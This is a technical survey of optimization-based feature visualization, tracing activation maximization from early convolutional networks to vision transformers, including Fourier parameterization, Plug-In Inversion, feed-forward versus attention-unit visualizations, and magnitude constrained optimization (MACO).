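# Optimization-based feature visualization for vision transformers and language models

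## How an input is optimized to show what a unit responds to (2009–2017)

Feature visualization is a way of studying a trained neural network. A researcher chooses part of the network, uses optimization to construct an input that activates that part as strongly as possible, and then examines the input. The method is also called activation maximization or, more loosely, "dreaming". The chosen part, or *unit*, may be a single neuron, a channel, one of a classifier's outputs, or a direction that combines many neurons. For an image classifier, the constructed input is a picture in which a person can sometimes recognize fur, wheels or a curved edge.

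Researchers developed the method between 2009 and 2017, mostly on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. Many later vision models and nearly all large language models use a different design, the transformer. The standard techniques produce poor images on vision transformers, and text poses a separate problem because words are discrete. Both problems are easier to understand after seeing how the original method works, including the parts that nobody fully understood at the time.

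### The objective, and one step of the search

Let f(x) be the activation of the unit when the network receives the input x. Feature visualization searches for

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where R is the regularizer, a number that grows as x becomes less acceptable as an input, and λ sets how much this counts against the activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the idea with a bound in place of the penalty: they maximized f(x) over all inputs of a fixed norm. The search needs some restriction of this kind, because otherwise it could often raise the activation without end by turning up the contrast.

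The search usually starts from a picture of random noise. The network processes the picture, which gives f(x). Then backpropagation, the algorithm that normally works out how each weight affects the training error, runs all the way back to the input and gives the gradient ∂f/∂x: for every pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. The weights stay frozen. Only the picture changes, by a small step of size ε:

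x(new) = x + ε (∂f/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x)

The loop then repeats, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

If the unit is linear, f(x) = a·x, and the penalty is λ‖x‖², the gradient is a − 2λx and the search settles at exactly x = a/(2λ). The resulting picture is the unit's weights drawn as an image. Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may stop at any of many local peaks.

Erhan and colleagues optimized inputs for units in two early kinds of deep network, trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They were surprised that, for a given unit, most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern. At 20 × 20 pixels, the results no longer agreed. They suspected that the method had worked because their data were simple, but thought convolutional networks might make it work for larger images.

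Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximized a class's score minus λ times the squared norm of the image. For the score, they used the logit, the number the network computes before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A class's probability can also rise because the other classes' scores fall, so maximizing it could produce an image that lacks signs of the other classes instead of one that shows the chosen class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from logits, but they were less sure why and suggested that the softmax may just be hard to optimize through.

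### Why ascent on raw pixels produces noise

With weak regularization, optimizing a full-sized image produces mostly noise, in fine patterns whose brightness flips from one pixel to the next. The unit responds very strongly to these patterns, though they mean nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues report that some of what the unit normally detects emerges after long optimization, but the noise still dominates the image.

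In the linear unit, noise that is barely visible can raise the activation a lot. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the unit's weights on them average 0.01 in absolute value. If each pixel value goes up by 0.01 where its weight is positive and down by 0.01 where its weight is negative, a viewer would hardly notice, but the activation rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. The small changes add up because each one increases the activation, and gradient ascent finds exactly these directions.

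The same arithmetic applies to adversarial examples, which are images with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found them by optimizing the input, as feature visualization does. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly classified photograph a wrong label of their choice. For the convolutional classifier AlexNet, an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that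 linear classifiers also have this problem, which many had thought was specific to deep networks. Theorists are still working on it, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

According to a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, unconstrained ascent tends to produce an adversarial example when it starts from a real photograph and an unrecognizable image when it starts from a random picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already produced many unrecognizable images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, some of which a network classified with 99.99% confidence.

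Another cause is specific to convolutional networks. Many of their layers shrink the image, either by moving the filter several pixels at a time (a strided convolution) or by pooling neighbouring values into one. Backpropagation through such a layer gives some pixels more gradient than their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation, but say they do not have all of it.

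### Penalties and random transformations

Simonyan's squared norm keeps contrast down but is nearly blind to noise: one could shuffle all the pixels of a photograph and its norm would stay the same. A better penalty has to compare neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used total variation,

R(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

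which sums the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. Their own task was slightly different, namely to reconstruct an image from the activations it had caused, but the penalty works the same way in both. With β = 1 they got isolated spikes, because this version charges for the total change in brightness and is indifferent to how abruptly the change happens. With β = 2 the spikes vanished and the image looked washed out. Sharp edges are also differences between neighbours, and the penalty cannot tell an edge that the unit responds to from noise.

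Blurring the picture slightly at every step has much the same effect and the same drawback. Olah and colleagues point out that blurring amounts to a squared-norm penalty that is stronger for fine detail. A bilateral filter, which smooths the picture but preserves edges, helps a little. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularizers and produced more recognizable pictures than any earlier attempt of its kind.

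Random transformations reduce the noise in another way. Before each step, the researcher shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a small random amount, so the search in effect maximizes the average of f over many slightly altered copies. A pattern that depends on the exact alignment of single pixels stops working when the picture moves by one pixel, while an eye or a wheel still works. The objective has no smoothness term, so edges can stay sharp. Olah and colleagues, for example, shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels at each of 2,560 steps. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) treats it as common knowledge among practitioners that deeper networks need more transformations and stronger ones.

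### The Fourier parameterization

The main technical novelty of 2017 left the objective alone and changed the variables. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). The Fourier transform F computes how much of each wave an image contains, and its inverse F⁻¹ rebuilds the image from these coefficients. Instead of pixels, the optimizer adjusts an array z of coefficients, and the network receives

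x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and w holds one fixed positive weight per frequency, large for low frequencies and small for high ones.

The chain rule shows what this does. Take one frequency with weight w, and let g be the slope of the activation with respect to the image's own coefficient, which is w times z. The slope with respect to z is then wg. A step of ascent changes z by εwg, and so it changes the image's coefficient by εw²g. If w is 1 for a broad wave and 1/50 for a fine one, equal slopes move the broad wave 2,500 times as far. (Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes between variables, and with Adam the ratio would be nearer 50.)

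The parameterization can produce any image x, because every weight is positive and we can set z = F(x)/w. The peaks of the objective therefore stay at the same images and keep the same heights. The parameterization changes the direction of steepest ascent, which is called preconditioning in optimization theory, and so changes the path of the search and the peak it reaches.

The weights w are based on the statistics of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so changing one pixel at a time is an unnatural way to alter an image. Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated as long as the correlation between pixels is the same everywhere in the picture, and the weights put all frequencies on the same scale. Olah and colleagues also measured how the colour channels vary together in the training images and optimized in a colour space without that correlation. They got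 much better pictures in less time, though they warn that a fair comparison is difficult because each variant needs its own settings.

The evidence presented is mixed on whether the parameterization is a regularizer or only a faster route to the same image. The image keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search has not reached a peak when it stops. But the parameterization alone still reduces noise when every other regularizer is switched off. To the extent that it only speeds up the low frequencies, the clean images depend partly on stopping the search early. On vision transformers, high frequencies get through despite the parameterization's weighting.

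The method matured in this form at Google Brain, whose researchers published the 2017 article in the online journal Distill and shared the code as the Lucid library. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced the library, along with notebooks that reproduce the pictures with one click.

### Learned priors, and whose picture it is

A stronger remedy is to learn from data what images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, trained a generator network G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. They then searched over codes to maximize f(G(h)), with a mild penalty on h. The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. Because G mostly produces images that resemble photographs, the results look almost real.

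But the image now depends on both the generator G and the network being studied. If a bird detector needs only a beak, G may well generate the whole bird, because it has learned that beaks come with heads and feathers. If the unit responds to a texture that G cannot generate, the search will return the closest thing G can generate, and a viewer won't be able to tell from the image that this has happened. Fel and colleagues conclude that one cannot separate the two networks' contributions.

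Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their survey but also describe a check. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the generator, trained on normal photographs, produced pictures in the swapped colours. It could also produce blurry and cut-up images, so the prior does not overwrite everything. However, the test concerns a broad property of the whole image, and it remains unclear whether a particular detail, such as a feather, comes from the unit or the generator.

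The difficulty exists in a weaker form for every regularizer. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that regularization is already an act of interpretation, since it expresses the network's internal states in terms of natural images so that people can read them. This seems right, and it applies to total variation as well as to generators, though to a lesser degree, because a preference for smoothness cannot add details such as feathers the way a generator can.

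### Why not just look through a dataset?

A simpler alternative to optimization is to run many real images through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this in 2009 but noted that it is hard to tell what the top images have in common, or which part of each one matters. The 2017 article makes this difficulty its central argument for optimization, which separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the causes.

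*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of the ambiguity, using the "Siberian husky" output of an ImageNet classifier. Images with several dogs, from the class "dogsled", scored extremely high, and so did images with snowy backgrounds. The photographs alone cannot show whether snow itself raises the score or just tends to surround huskies. An optimized picture begins without dogs or snow, so whatever appears in it should be there because it raised the score or because the regularizer favoured it.

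In one case from the survey, optimized images led to a discovery about a captioning network. Images optimized to make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches and trees but no birds. This suggested that the network might report a bird without seeing one. To test this hypothesis, the bird was erased from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird.

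The argument is incomplete, because adversarial noise causes a unit to activate just as a beak does. Optimization finds some sufficient cause, and the regularizer steers the search towards causes that also operate on ordinary images. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from unregularized optimization, which produces noise, to dataset search. More regularization produces more realistic examples but also increases the risk of misleading correlations.

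A single optimized picture can also mislead by showing only one of the things that a unit responds to. The picture for one neuron of GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimized several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. They checked this result against real images from the dataset, which supported it and included a spoon with a fur-like surface. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which made them doubt that single neurons are the right thing to visualize.

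### Transformers, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, and the model looks up its embedding, a learned vector, in a table. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and computes each patch's embedding from its pixels. Both models also record each token's position. A stack of blocks then updates each token's vector by adding to it.

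Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value vector for every token. A softmax turns the products of one token's query with the tokens' keys into weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. Any patch can draw on any other in a single step, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The feed-forward layer then treats each token separately. It widens the vector, typically by a factor of four, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. People usually call the entries of the widened vector the transformer's neurons.

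The neuron for cats, foxes and cars is an example of a general problem, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, offers an explanation. The network can give each feature a direction in activation space, the space of all possible combinations of neuron activations, and let these directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm while only a few features are active at once, but it means that each neuron helps represent several features. Szegedy and colleagues had found that the images which most activate a random direction share as much meaning as those for a single neuron. Olah and colleagues also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons.

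If features are directions, a *sparse autoencoder* can be used to look for them. It is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers, the latents, for instance by s = ReLU(Eh + b), where E and b are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder reconstructs h as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents, so that only a few are active for any given input. Erhan and colleagues had mentioned a sparse code in passing, as a way to stop an autoencoder with more code units than inputs from merely copying its input. Since the encoder is differentiable almost everywhere, a latent can be used as f(x) in the objective, just as a neuron can.

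## The first visualizations of vision transformers (2021–2022)

By 2021, vision transformers were competing with convolutional networks on ImageNet, but the best methods for generating images of classes did not carry over to them. DeepInversion (2020) produced natural-looking colours and textures using the batch normalization layers in many convolutional networks. These layers store each channel's mean and variance over the training images, and DeepInversion penalized images whose channel statistics differed from the stored ones. Vision transformers have no batch normalization, so they store no such statistics. The older method DeepDream needs only a squared-norm penalty and a total variation penalty, but the best weights for these penalties vary widely between networks.

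### Plug-In Inversion

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) relied on augmentations, which alter the image during the search, instead of penalties. Their follow-up paper dates this work to 2021. The method visualizes only whole classes. It minimizes −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had preferred the logit.

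Two of the augmentations control where things appear. Without them, the search tended to scatter parts of the object towards the edges or cut the object in two. *Centering* first optimizes a small square in the middle and then widens it with a border of random noise. *Zoom* starts at a low resolution and enlarges the picture in stages, so that the overall shape forms before the details. Plug-In Inversion combines the two in seven stages of 400 steps each. For a final size of 224 pixels, it starts from a 28-pixel square of noise. The first stage enlarges this to 42 pixels, adds a border of noise to reach 56 and optimizes the result. The last stage enlarges the picture to 210 pixels and adds a border to reach 224.

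*Jitter* shifts the picture by a random amount at every step, as earlier methods did. *ColorShift*, which was new, replaces the picture x by

σx − μ

with a separate σ and μ for each colour channel. The shift μ is a random number between −1 and 1. The factor σ is e raised to such a number, so it changes the contrast by a factor between about 0.37 and 2.7. *Ensembling* averages the loss over as many as 32 copies of the picture with different ColorShifts. One or two copies already gave satisfactory pictures, which matters for vision transformers because their memory use limits the number of copies.

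Ghiasi and colleagues showed the effect of ColorShift on an adversarially trained convolutional network. Without ColorShift, a low weight on the total variation penalty left noise in the picture and a high weight blurred it. With ColorShift, the weight hardly mattered, and the search worked even without the penalty. They conjecture that a picture can otherwise score well just by having plausible colours, and that ColorShift prevents this. They also compared some augmentations on an ordinary convolutional network, but not on a vision transformer, so it is unclear how much each one contributes there.

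They tuned the settings on a ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, and then used them unchanged on dozens of other networks. These included other convolutional networks, the original vision transformer, and its variants DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twins. They also included MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which process patches without attention.

Plug-In Inversion compared its method with DeepDream by using each to make one picture per class from ViT-B/32, a base-size vision transformer with 32 × 32 pixel patches, and then running a range of other pretrained networks on the pictures. On average, these networks assigned the intended class to 77.0% of the Plug-In Inversion pictures and 35.2% of the DeepDream pictures. ViT-B/32 itself classified both sets perfectly, so a high score in the network under study is no evidence that the picture contains anything recognizable, even to another network.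 For pictures made from ResMLP, the two methods were about equal, at 49.2% for Plug-In Inversion and 51.3% for DeepDream.

### From classes to internal units

The same group then turned to units inside the network. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, defined the unit as follows. At layer l, the transformer holds a vector A(l, p) for each patch p. Take the i-th entry of this vector at every patch, which gives the transformer's equivalent of a channel, and add the entries up:

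f(x) = Σₚ A(l, p)ᵢ

The search maximizes this sum over several altered copies of the picture, less a penalty for total variation:

x* = argmax Σₖ [ f(aₖ(x)) − λ TV(aₖ(x)) ]

Here a₁ to a₈ are eight random alterations, and λ is 0.00005. (The published formula has a plus sign before the last term, which would reward roughness. The text describes the term as a penalty, so the plus must be a slip.)

Each alteration is a shift of up to 32 pixels in both directions, then a ColorShift, then added Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise falls linearly from 0.5 at the start to 0 at the end. The eight alterations are new at every step. The Adam optimizer takes 400 steps, with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0. A picture takes at most 90 seconds on one graphics card.

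The paper calls the added noise "Gaussian smoothing", but it smooths the objective, not the picture. As with random shifts, the search maximizes an average of f over altered copies of the picture, and this averaging flattens any peak narrower than the noise. As the noise decreases, the search can add finer detail.

Unlike Plug-In Inversion, this method does not use zoom or centering, and it returns to total variation regularization. Centering would probably have helped little, because the objective rewards the unit's activation at every patch and there is no single object to center.

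### Gravel, a lizard and a map of patches

Ghiasi and colleagues set each optimized picture beside the ImageNet photographs that activated the same unit most. For one unit in layer 5, the optimized picture looks like gravel, while the validation photograph that activates the unit most shows a lizard on a pebbly road. Someone with only the photograph might well conclude that the unit detects lizards. The researchers therefore mapped the unit's activation at each patch of the photograph. The map is bright on the gravel and dark on the lizard.

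This is the same ambiguity as with the husky and the snow, and here two kinds of evidence support the same answer. But the map is easy to read only if a patch's vector still describes that patch, which isn't guaranteed because attention mixes the patches from the first layer onwards. Ghiasi and colleagues were surprised to find that the maps matched the regions of the image even in deep layers.

The last layer was the exception. A unit there that responds to shopping carts is active almost evenly across the whole picture. Two experiments on ViT-B/16, which uses 16 × 16 pixel patches, help explain why. Besides the patches, this model has a *class token*, an extra item in the sequence whose final vector goes to the classifier. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token apart from the patches until the last of the 12 blocks, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.20% to 78.61%. They also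 applied the classifier, without retraining, to the final vector of a single patch in place of the class token's, and accuracy was still 75.75% on average over patches. The last block apparently spreads much the same information over all tokens, so a map from that layer can't show where in the picture the unit's feature is.

### Readable neurons and unreadable keys

ViT-B/16 represents each patch as a vector of 768 numbers, which expands to 3,072 inside the feed-forward layers. Ghiasi and colleagues first tried to visualize single entries of the keys, queries and values in the attention layers. They got high-frequency patterns, the kind of adversarial noise that unregularized search produces on convolutional networks, and the images from layer 1 looked no different from those from layer 11. When they applied the same method to the 3,072 feed-forward neurons, they got recognizable textures,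 parts and objects. They measured these neurons' activations just after the nonlinearity (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU).

They then visualized units in 38 models, including DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twins variants, to show that the method works widely. The evidence that it fails on keys, queries and values is much thinner. For each of these three types, the paper has pictures of three units in each of two layers, 18 in all. The authors judged both the successes and the failures by eye, without using a score or testing other viewers.

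Still, the contrast is striking. They suggest that a vision transformer packs so much information into 768 dimensions that many concepts have to share each entry, so a picture that maximizes one entry shows a jumble. In their account, the wider feed-forward layer has room to keep the concepts apart. This explanation is close to the superposition hypothesis, with the number of dimensions as the bottleneck.

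### Too few dimensions, or the wrong axes?

If crowding is the cause, readability should depend on the number of features per dimension, and nobody had counted the features. DeiT-tiny, one of the 38 models, has vectors with 192 entries and therefore 768 neurons in each feed-forward layer, as many as there are entries in the unreadable keys of ViT-B/16. Ghiasi and colleagues include images from DeiT-tiny in their evidence that the method works, so 768 dimensions can't be too few in themselves. This rules out the simplest version of the crowding explanation but doesn't refute crowding in general, because a small model may also represent fewer features.

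Width is also not the only difference between a key and a feed-forward neuron. The neuron has passed through a nonlinear function and the key has not, and this affects whether a single entry means anything. The network uses queries and keys only through their products q·k. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace every query q in a head by Mq and every key k by (Mᵀ)⁻¹k. Then

(Mq)·((Mᵀ)⁻¹k) = qᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹k = q·k

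so every attention weight stays the same, and so does everything the model does. But the individual entries are now completely different mixtures. The same trick works for values, if the next matrix undoes the change. An entry of a key is thus one arbitrary axis among infinitely many that would have served equally well, and there is no particular reason for a concept to lie along it. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) accordingly characterizes heads only by quantities that do not depend on the choice of axes.

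A feed-forward layer does not have this freedom. GELU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the vector before GELU changes what the layer computes. The nonlinearity thus gives the layer a *privileged basis*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), both on language models, argue that this makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. The reasoning also applies to vision transformers, which have the same kind of layer.

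There is another reason to doubt that the number of dimensions is what matters. A feed-forward neuron computes GELU(w·u + b), where u is the 768-dimensional vector that enters the layer, and w and b are learned. GELU rises with its input, apart from a small dip below zero, so at a single patch the picture that activates the neuron most is the one that makes w·u largest. With a sum over patches, the match is only approximate, because GELU flattens negative values. The readable picture of a neuron is therefore, in effect, a picture of one *direction* in a 768-dimensional space. That space evidently contains readable directions, and the wide layer cannot contain any information that was not already in u, but it spreads that information over axes that suit it better.

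Experiments on small language models support the idea that the axes outside the feed-forward layers are arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares the residual streams of nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The *residual stream* is the running vector of each token, to which every block adds its output. A sparse autoencoder from one run failed completely on another, but after a single rotation of the axes it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked like random draws. Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream of vision transformers, ranging from low-level patterns to high-level semantics (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*).

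Width may also matter. A model that represents more than 768 features cannot give each one its own axis in a 768-dimensional space, whatever the nonlinearity, and 3,072 neurons provide four times as many axes. But Ghiasi and colleagues compared a narrow vector without a nonlinearity to a wide one with a nonlinearity, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by training otherwise identical transformers with feed-forward layers of different widths and comparing the pictures. The nonlinearity seems more important, because a neuron's picture is already a picture of a direction in the narrow space.

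The failed examples in the paper's appendix come from the vectors that enter the attention layers. They show four units in each of the 12 layers, with the most activating photograph next to each optimized picture. The paper describes the early layers as roughly meaningful and the deeper ones as not, and takes this as support for crowding, because early layers have fewer features to represent. Every layer has a width of 768, so the result is consistent with a growing number of features sharing the same space. It is also consistent with the units being arbitrary axes, because a random mixture of edges and colours still looks like a texture, while a random mixture of dog, wheel and volcano is unrecognizable.

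The pictures for the keys, queries and values of layer 1 count against the crowding explanation. These keys, queries and values are linear functions of the vector that enters the layer and have the same width as that vector, yet the paper describes their pictures as no better than those from layer 11. This is weak evidence because there are so few pictures. The 48 failed examples also provide fewer than 48 independent cases, because each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, and a unit's picture can resemble its picture one layer earlier.

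### Later attempts outside the feed-forward layers

Maximizing an attention head's score q·k avoids the problem of arbitrary axes, because the score stays the same under any change of axes. Ottlik tried this on DeiT-S/16 in *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, a set of informal, undated slides. The objective was one head's pre-softmax score for a chosen query patch and a chosen key patch. Ottlik called the results "weird", and a viewer could hardly tell which parts of a picture served the query and which the key. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a product can grow through either factor. In the early layers, the class token or a patch close to the query often still had a higher score than the chosen key patch after optimization. Ottlik had more success with feed-forward neurons, whose pictures went from plain textures in the first layer to faces and eyes in the fourth.

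In *Explainability Perspectives on a Vision Transformer*, Marx, Kim and colleagues (2024) also adapted the method to attention scores and reported that heads focus on more complex patterns in deeper layers. Heads are difficult to visualize in language models too. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, a head is harder to visualize than a neuron partly because it combines a circuit that determines where it attends with one that determines what it passes on, and because it acts across the whole context.

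Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, returned to single entries of the 768-dimensional vectors of ViT-B/16, summing each over all tokens. They used a Fourier parameterization with random transformations and 1,000 steps. Their published pictures cover layers 1 to 5, with fine dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers and more complex images after that. They found that large vision transformers were harder to optimize and that interpretable pictures were harder to get in deeper layers, which they link to model size and less informative gradients. They don't mention the choice of axes, though the pattern is similar to the one in the failed examples of 2022.

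### What the readable images revealed

In ViT-B/32, the feed-forward visualizations changed with depth much as they do in convolutional networks. Early layers showed edges and textures, and deeper layers showed parts and then whole objects. This progression was not guaranteed, because attention could in principle pick out large shapes in the first layer.

Ghiasi and colleagues also noticed that pictures from vision transformers had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. One unit in layer 6 of ViT-B/16 seems to detect grass together with snow. Its top photograph shows a wolf, and the patch map is active on the ground around the wolf but not on the wolf itself.

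The visualizations suggested that vision transformers use backgrounds more than convolutional networks do, so the researchers tested this on photographs. ImageNet supplies rectangular boxes around the objects in some of its images. The researchers masked everything inside the boxes and measured top-five accuracy, which is how often the right class is among a network's five highest scores. Four vision transformers kept 28% to 34% of their normal accuracy, and four convolutional networks kept 16% to 20%. When they masked the background instead, the vision transformers kept 94% to 96% and the convolutional networks 87% to 91%. This second result is harder to interpret, because a box around a wolf also contains some grass and snow, which a network that is good with backgrounds could use. The networks also differ in size and training, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. In a related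 test, vision transformers lost less accuracy than convolutional networks when the researchers filtered out fine detail.

The most surprising pictures came from vision transformers trained with CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions. A caption may mention a mood, a viewpoint or how many objects are present, which a label such as "wolf" does not. In a CLIP-trained model, the picture produced for one layer-10 unit showed what look like skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated the unit most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, and the researchers interpreted it as representing morbidity. The picture for another unit in the same layer showed a disco ball. The photographs that activated that unit most showed boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer, so the researchers labelled it "music". Other units seemed to respond to views from above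 or to sharply divided images, such as before-and-after pictures. The researchers found no such units in vision transformers trained only to classify.

In these cases, the interpretation depends heavily on the photographs. Anyone who saw only the optimized pictures would have called the two layer-10 units a skull detector and a disco-ball detector. For another unit, the optimized picture was misleading because it showed a crowd of people. The photographs contained many copies of all sorts of objects, so the unit apparently responds to repetition of any object.

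The photographs also don't show whether a unit that responds to skulls, weapons and zombies represents morbidity as a single concept or is shared by several features, like the GoogLeNet neuron for cats, foxes and cars, except that these features have a common theme. Training on captions would encourage either arrangement, since words for these things tend to occur together. One could test whether the unit still responds to morbid images that contain none of these objects, but the paper reports no such test.

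## Why the Fourier regularizer fails on vision transformers, and fixing the spectrum instead (2023)

Ghiasi and colleagues got their readable pictures with total variation and random transformations, without the Fourier parameterization that had worked well in 2017. Fel and colleagues tried that parameterization on vision transformers and on ResNet50V2, a 50-layer convolutional network. It failed on both, no matter how many random transformations they added. They attributed the failure to too much fine detail and proposed magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), which prevents it.

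### The spectrum of the failed pictures

Fel and colleagues made ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by maximizing the logits of a vision transformer. They averaged the magnitude of each Fourier component over all the pictures and compared it with the average for the ImageNet training photographs. The optimized pictures had much more energy at high frequencies. They did not see this excess with LeNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks.

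Their explanation is that the weights favouring low frequencies may stop working when a network is too deep, so high frequencies eventually get through. The weights do allow this, because they control how fast a wave grows but don't limit how strong it can become.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a broad wave has weight 1 and a fine wave has weight 1/50, which is also their typical ratio of strengths in photographs. The Adam optimizer moves every coefficient z by about the same amount per step, as long as its slope keeps the same sign. If that amount is 1, the broad wave grows by 1 per step and the fine wave by 0.02, so their ratio matches that of a photograph. Now suppose the broad wave stops raising the activation once it reaches a strength of 20, because the picture already contains the shape the unit responds to, while the fine wave still raises the activation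 a little.

| Steps | Broad wave | Fine wave | Fine wave relative to broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 1/50 |
| 200 | 20 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

After 1,000 steps, the fine wave is as strong as the broad one, which makes it 50 times too strong for a photograph. Plain gradient ascent would keep the fine wave weak for longer, but the wave would still grow as long as its slope stayed positive.

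A penalty sets a soft limit. With the squared norm, as in the linear example, if a network responds twice as strongly to the fine wave, the optimized image contains twice as much of it.

This calculation shows how the weights could fail, but it doesn't show that they fail this way on a vision transformer. The published spectra are of finished pictures, so someone would have to record the spectrum during the search to see whether the fine waves catch up late.

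### Optimizing only the phase

MACO removes the growth altogether. A Fourier coefficient is a complex number, and it can be written in two ways:

z = a + ib = re^(iφ)

The 2017 method adjusts a and b. In the second form, r = √(a² + b²) is the magnitude of the wave, and the angle φ is its phase, which determines where the crests of the wave lie. Fel and colleagues fix the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images D, such as ImageNet,

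r = average of |F(x)| over x in D

and let the optimizer change only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ)))) ]

Here τ is a random alteration of the picture, and E is the average over such alterations. The magnitudes only need to be computed once. The search has half as many variables as before and no penalty weight λ to tune. At every step, the picture has exactly the average spectrum of the photographs.

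For a linear unit f(x) = a·x, the solution has a simple form. Let s and θ be the magnitude and phase of the Fourier transform of the unit's weights at a given frequency. Up to a constant factor, the activation is

f = Σ rs cos(φ − θ)

with one term per frequency. Each term is largest when φ = θ, so the best picture combines the phases of the unit's weights with the magnitudes of an average photograph. No frequency can contribute more than rs. If the unit is very sensitive to a fine wave, the search can line up the crests of that wave with the unit's weights, but it cannot make the wave stronger.

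Fel and colleagues fix the magnitude rather than the phase because they take experiments on human vision to show that people recognize objects by phase. But one of the five papers they cite concludes that people categorize scenes rapidly by amplitude, another word for magnitude.

A natural spectrum also does not guarantee a natural picture. Combining the same magnitudes with random phases gives an image resembling clouds. Conversely, hardly any real photograph has exactly the average spectrum, so MACO could not reproduce most photographs even if they activated the unit more than anything else.

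MACO therefore still needs alterations, but only two. The first adds random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each pixel. The second crops the picture at random, on average to 25% of its size, and enlarges the crop. The search takes 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam.

### A transparency map from the gradients

Even a good visualization usually has areas that do nothing for the unit, and a viewer may read meaning into them. MACO can fade these areas out at almost no extra cost. To find the slope for the phases, backpropagation first has to compute the slope for the pixels:

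∂f/∂φ = (∂f/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

Fel and colleagues store the pixel gradients ∂f/∂x from every step and average them at the end to make a transparency map. The finished picture is opaque where the gradients were large and transparent elsewhere. The map doesn't affect the optimization. This resembles SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over several noisy copies of a photograph to show which pixels matter.

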